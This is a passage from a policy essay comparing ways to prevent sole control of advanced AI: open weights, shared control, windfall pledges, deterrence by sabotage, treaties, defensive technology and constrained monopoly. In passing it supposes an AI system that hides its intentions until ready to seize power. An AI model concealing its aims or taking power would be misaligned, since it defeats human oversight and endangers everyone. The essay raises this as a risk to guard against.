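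He fears sole control, but his answer is to keep the rival behind. He wants the United States to withhold advanced chips from China and stop large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. If he is right about the secret model, models released openly by other people would prevent the danger only if they were strong enough to resist it.

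Amodei's second fear is misuse. He wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He disagrees with the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and gives biology as the main counterexample. An AI might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

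Critics can point to an American export-control order that in June barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic found the order impossible to enforce on a shared service and switched both models off worldwide. It objected that other companies' models had the same abilities, and a month later The Next Web compared this objection with the case for open weights. If similar models are available elsewhere, a restriction mainly affects people who obey it. The comparison is limited, though, because Anthropic could switch its models off, which nobody could have done if the weights had been public.

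Governments have not settled on a policy either. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a plan for testing advanced models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the plan covers closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities, which companies would submit voluntarily. American open-weight models are exempt for now, although the government might examine them if their abilities improve sharply. The exemption is easier to defend while open models are weaker than closed ones. If they catch up, the government would be exempting equally capable models, even though companies can withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one.

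In November the US government had not restricted Chinese models, but it was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of them. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that some officials feared China was trying to make American firms dependent on its technology. Lichtenberg (2026) judged the industry letter closer to Beijing's framing of the issue than to OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings.

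OpenAI still says it believes in broad access, but for its strongest models it now means access only on OpenAI's terms. In 2015 Altman promised that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was important to "democratize" AI and its use, and that more models and more use were good.

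A dispute with SpaceX shows that access to OpenAI's models depends on OpenAI's consent. In August OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had bought, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It proposed to end access on 12 November, then extended the deadline. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that gives more programmers access to OpenAI's advanced Astra models through the tool, now called Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that the deal includes stronger protections on how people use the models.

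The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* observes that leading American laboratories do not release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. It proposes that they publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent tests, and in return be able to cooperate on security without breaking competition law. A schedule would make openness more dependable than it was at OpenAI, which could stop publishing whenever it liked.

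### Why Alexander became neutral

Alexander no longer opposes open models, although he doubts they can remain safe forever. One reason he changed his mind is that people who download a model cannot improve it, since training a better one takes enormous computing power. Dr. Amoral can therefore do little more than use what Dr. Good releases.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. If developers have learned to make the closed models safe by the time open ones become dangerous, they will have six months to use the closed models to study the threat and prepare a defence. That is a demanding condition, since the paper also says that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably share human aims.

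He also expects small disasters to come before large ones. He thinks people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a future danger but demand action after the first serious harm, as they did after the 11 September attacks. If criminals use open models to break into many companies, he expects governments to ban the models long before the internet collapses. He therefore thinks safety campaigners should not use up their political influence on a ban now, because they need it to address AI systems that might try to seize power. A clever system would hide its intentions until it was ready, so no smaller disaster would warn people first.

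Alexander sees benefits in waiting. If AI becomes essential to ordinary life, people who own their models will be freer than people who can use AI only as a company permits. The supporters of open models are also powerful and determined, so he would rather let them try to make openness work than fight them and probably lose.

He concedes that biological weapons are the weak point in his argument. Most terrorists who try to use them fail, and he expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. An attack that killed two people instead of one could then provoke a ban in time. But such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so there might not be an attack between the time AI can double the deaths and the time it can multiply them a thousandfold.

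Suppose people attempt such an attack once every five years on average, and AI takes one year to go from the smaller effect to the larger. If attempts are independent, there is about an 82% chance that nobody attempts an attack during that year, which would leave people without a warning. Alexander thinks AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If they became ten times as frequent, the chance of no warning would fall to about 14%. He also thinks hacking alone would probably alarm people enough to act.

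A warning is useful only if governments can still respond. They could forbid the release of stronger models, but could not recall the ones people had already downloaded. A ban in one country would not bind developers in another. Amodei similarly argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop an attacker who is not a legitimate business. Alexander's plan works only if the first small attack comes before the release of a much more dangerous model, and if governments then persuade every developer able to build one not to publish it.

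## Other ways to guard against a rival's control

So far the Pluralists have chosen between secrecy and publication. In the main example, they should publish if the risk of disaster is below 33%. If they had a third option worth 0.50, compared with 0.37 for secrecy, that limit would fall to about 9%, because publishing would have to be better than the third option as well as secrecy.

To compare the alternatives, it helps to ask whether each one prevents sole control, what danger it adds, whether people can reverse it, and whether it works only if they trust the rival.

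### Sharing control of one machine

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggests that rivals have less reason to race if they can share control of a single system, because a group that is behind will still have a say.

Critch and Krueger describe several ways to guard against a rival's control. A machine might run only after several people enter their passwords, or each group might keep a part that the machine needs. Two developers with separate systems could also trade rights over them. For example, if the Alpha Institute worries about the risks the Beta Institute might take, it can give Beta some control over how Alpha uses the technology in exchange for similar control over Beta's use.

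The Pluralists and the Unifiers could build one machine with two locks, with each group holding one key. Neither could then use the machine against the other, and no careless town would own a copy. They may also run it more safely than either would alone. The Unifiers might accept some risk of disaster to spread their way of life, but the Pluralists would not accept that risk for a goal they oppose. But the two groups could agree to use the machine against everybody else. Critch and Krueger warn about such collusion, and about committees whose members talk one another into a mistake or each leave it to the others to watch for danger.

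The partners also need a rule for switching the machine off. Suppose any one of ten groups can stop it. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so needlessly in a given year, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. If instead all ten must agree, and each independently recognises a real danger 90% of the time, they will stop a dangerous machine only about 35% of the time. A group that can switch off a machine the country depends on can also use that right for blackmail. Critch and Krueger therefore want the right to be revocable, but anyone who could revoke all the other groups' rights would have close to sole control.

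Shared control requires some trust from the start, because each group has to believe that the other isn't secretly using what it learns to build a second machine. As in other bargains, each group may also demand too much because it is optimistic about winning the race. Critch and Krueger suggest that a trusted third party could help the groups agree on which of them was likely to win, and that the likely winner could then have slightly more influence.

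### Sharing the proceeds

The Windfall Clause can make a race safer even if firms pledge only part of their winnings, and the model by Bova and colleagues shows by how much. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.9, and each pledges half the prize to causes it considers 20% as bad as a disaster. The winner gets 0.5 from the half it keeps and 0.4 from the donations, a total of 0.9. The loser gets 0.05 and 0.4, a total of 0.45. Losing is now half as good as winning, as if enmity had fallen to 0.5. In general:

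**Enmity after the pledge = enmity × (1 − fraction pledged) ÷ (1 − fraction pledged × enmity towards the donations)**

If both teams know each other's capabilities and μ is 1.5, the pledge lowers the disaster risk from 48% to about 30%. Before they know who is ahead, each team's expected value rises from about 0.29 to 0.48. If they pledge everything, the risk disappears and each team's expected value rises to 0.80.

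In the model, firms also gain more from pledging when the race is more dangerous. Even a firm that knows it is ahead may want to join. If the leader would otherwise face a 40% risk of disaster, a pledge of about 45% by every firm would remove that risk and raise the leader's expected value from 0.60 to about 0.91.

These results depend on the pledges taking effect only if every competitor joins, the winner being able to divide the prize, and nobody considering a rival's success worse than a disaster. They also depend on the winner paying. Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to abandon the agreement during the race, but this finding doesn't cover what a firm would do after winning safely, when it has nothing more to gain from paying. They acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

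That is a serious weakness for someone who fears sole control, because no court can make the Unifiers pay if they win. If the Pluralists expect this, the pledge doesn't make losing less frightening, so it doesn't make them more careful. The clause is better suited to firms that will still have to obey a government after the race.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how states could prevent a monopoly without sharing the technology. If one state tries to gain lasting dominance by building superintelligence, its rivals can sabotage the project. A state that expects this has little reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself. They think it already describes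 relations between the leading AI powers.

A state would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make the computers fail more often. If that was not enough, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the site. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a developer could prevent all this by putting the data centre underground. Construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

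To keep sabotage from turning into war, they want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, because deterrence works only on opponents who respond sensibly to threats. Their proposal therefore depends on few actors owning the technology, and publishing it would create many more owners.

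Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that such a standoff could last. Attacks on data centres do not stop people from inventing better algorithms and chips, which may eventually let them build powerful AI without a huge, visible facility. Better security might also keep out spies and hackers, leaving states with only missiles to threaten with. A state that mistook an ordinary data centre for a dangerous project could then start a nuclear war. The threat also cannot deter a government that doesn't know about it.

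They do not reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to war, and a standoff might give researchers time to make AI safer. The length of the standoff matters a great deal, because the risk of war accumulates. If a standoff had a 3% chance of causing a ruinous war each year, the risk would be about 9% over three years and 26% over ten.

The Pluralists could threaten to burn down the Unifiers' workshop. They would not have to trust any promise, but they would have to know where the workshop was. If the Unifiers could build the machine from ordinary parts in any cellar, the Pluralists would have nothing to threaten.

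### Agreeing not to build it

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. People who want the United States to race assume that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. If that assumption is right, other nuclear powers may attack before the project is finished. If nobody attacks, the developers may lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army. If they keep control, the few people in charge will have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies.

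Katzke and Futerman therefore compare the situation to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with the following values for one side.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This side races | 2 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be better whatever the rival did. But with the values in the table, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. Even inspections that are far from perfect can then give both sides enough confidence to hold back.

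This encouraging result depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 2, the state would hold back only if it were at least 33% confident that its rival would too. At 9.9 it would need to be 91% confident, and above 10 it would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. The Unifiers may be in this last position, because mutual restraint leaves the country with the variety they object to.

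Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer reasons to think that racing while a rival holds back is worth less than it appears. A small lead may not be enough to dominate everyone, and a rival that falls behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage the project. Racing also makes the rival more likely to race, because it suggests that restraint is hopeless. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 5 to each side and racing alone is worth 3, so a state would need to be 33% confident that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. They warn readers to rely only on the order of these values, so the percentage is an illustration, not an estimate of how much trust real governments need.

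The two papers differ over enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think that the danger of war may be enough to make rational governments keep an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that penalties would have to be very strong, perhaps even for small violations, and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. The Unifiers' position supports the second view, because a group that would rather race needs a penalty as well as reassurance.

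Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating without learning so many military secrets that their hosts refuse to let them in. This is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on it. Ordinary AI meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres and nobody would yet be using its product. They acknowledge that detection would be harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or use much less computing power.

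The order in which the Pluralists try these options therefore matters. If they seek an agreement first, they can still publish if they discover in time that it has failed. If they publish first, every town with the design would have to join any later agreement and admit inspectors.

### Spreading defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in 2023 speeding up the development of technologies that make defence easier. He called this approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for "defensive" or "decentralised". Cleaner indoor air, for example, slows the spread of both natural and engineered diseases. The aim is to make people safer without putting one authority in charge of protecting them.

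The Pluralists could keep the machine secret but publish a cipher it can't read and a lock that stops it from disabling weapons. If both worked, the Unifiers couldn't rule the country even if they finished their machine. The towns would receive only these protections, whereas a defender-first period would give them the machine itself.

However, defence is hard to separate from offence. The Unifiers might learn from the lock how the machine attacks, which would help them build one. A shield can also make its owner freer to attack by removing the fear of retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues include a missile shield among the inventions that could let one state dominate the rest. They note that the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable. The Pluralists should therefore make sure the towns have the lock before the Unifiers can use it to protect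 themselves while they attack.

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* objects more broadly that defenders would have to protect against every cheap weapon that could destroy the world. If there were 20 such weapons, each with an independent 95% chance of having a workable defence, the chance of a workable defence against all of them would be only 36%. Attackers can also look for gaps or release two diseases at once, which may be much cheaper than preparing for several. The essay claims that the cost of defence grows exponentially while the cost of attack grows only linearly, but gives no evidence for these rates.

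This is a good reason not to release a dangerous machine merely because some defences exist. It is a weaker objection to publishing the defences while keeping the machine secret. The lock must work against every method the Unifiers could use to take control of the towns, but it doesn't have to stop every disease.

### The case for a constrained monopoly

Some people conclude that if a technology makes attack much cheaper than defence, one authority should control it, with limits on what that authority can do. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* predicts that advanced AI will make extremely destructive weapons cheap, and that the cost of training such an AI will keep falling. Threats of retaliation can restrain a few nuclear states, but they become less reliable as the number of owners grows. The essay concludes that a central authority must ban others from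 obtaining the technology and be strong enough to enforce the ban. It predicts that the US and Chinese governments will take on this role.

Other people could still enjoy many of the benefits. For example, they might use an AI that designs medicines once the authority had made sure it would not design biological weapons. According to the essay, a few generous rulers could give everybody a good life at little cost. If harsher rulers tried to stop them, the generous ones could threaten to retaliate, much as North Korea uses its nuclear weapons to deter the far stronger United States.

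*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* also suggests that concentration may be the least bad practical option. It argues that past balances of power depended on rulers needing their subjects and having limited information about them. Wide access to an AI that can create new weapons and better AIs would not have these conditions to support it and would probably not stay stable.

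Whether this option is better for the Pluralists than publication depends on how likely the monopoly's limits are to hold and how dangerous publication is. Suppose a monopoly carries no risk of disaster and is worth 0.5 to them if its limits hold and 0.1 if they fail. If publication carries a 70% risk of disaster, it is worth about 0.17, and the monopoly is better if its limits have more than about a 16% chance of holding. If publication carries a 20% risk, it is worth 0.44, and the limits need more than about an 85% chance of holding for the monopoly to be better.

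One reader of the essay replied that unchecked rulers will not simply be generous, because many people enjoy having power over others. The reader argued that ordinary people gained political influence when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that their usefulness as workers had never protected them, since a ruler can also profit from slaves. North Korea's weapons protect its government from foreigners, but its citizens have no comparable weapons to use against that government. The reader therefore welcomed cheap weapons that would let ordinary people harm the powerful.

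This is a poor argument for spreading weapons that could kill everyone. A peasant with a gun could threaten a knight but not a continent, and guns alone don't explain democracy. But the reader identifies a real problem with a constrained monopoly. A rule restrains a ruler only if somebody can make him obey it, and under sole control nobody outside can. Katzke and Futerman similarly conclude that if an American project won, democracy's survival would depend on the goodwill and competence of the few people who controlled the system.

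The essay's safeguards depend on more than one party having power. Generous rulers could restrain harsh ones only if both had weapons. The United States and China could hold each other to an agreement, but people in other countries could not enforce promises made to them. The argument therefore supports a small group of independent owners better than a single owner, though even this arrangement may be safe only for the group's members.

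Engineers might instead build the limits into the technology. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. This could work without outside enforcement, but outsiders would have to check the system before its owner gained sole control. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a fast, secret race would leave enough time or openness for political oversight.

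Trying to create a monopoly is also dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that satellites would easily spot a government project of this kind, and that China would act against an American one before it was finished. Trying to set up an authority to prevent a disastrous war could therefore cause one before the authority had any power to enforce peace.

### The options compared

| Option | Does it prevent sole control? | What danger does it add? | Can people reverse it? | Does it need trust in the rival? |
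|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the design | Yes, if enough people can use it before anyone attacks | Careless or malicious owners and a closer race | No | No |
| Sharing control of one machine | Yes, while nobody can seize it or build another | Deadlock, blackmail and collusion against outsiders | Yes, if the partners agree | Yes, to begin with |
| Sharing the proceeds | No | Little, though people may rely on a promise the winner breaks | Yes, and the winner may do so alone | Yes, unless a court can make the winner pay |
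| Threatening sabotage | Yes, while the threat works | War, possibly by mistake | The threat can end, but its damage may be permanent | No, but the rival must believe the threat |
| Agreeing not to build it | Yes, while everyone complies | A secret project could gain a lead | Yes | Some, though inspections reduce the need |
| Spreading defences first | Only if they block every route to control | Clues for attackers, or a shield for one | No, but the machine itself can stay secret | No |
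| Creating a constrained monopoly | No, it only limits how the holder uses control | War beforehand, or permanent abuse if the limits fail | Only if the holder allows it | Yes, if the rival is the holder |
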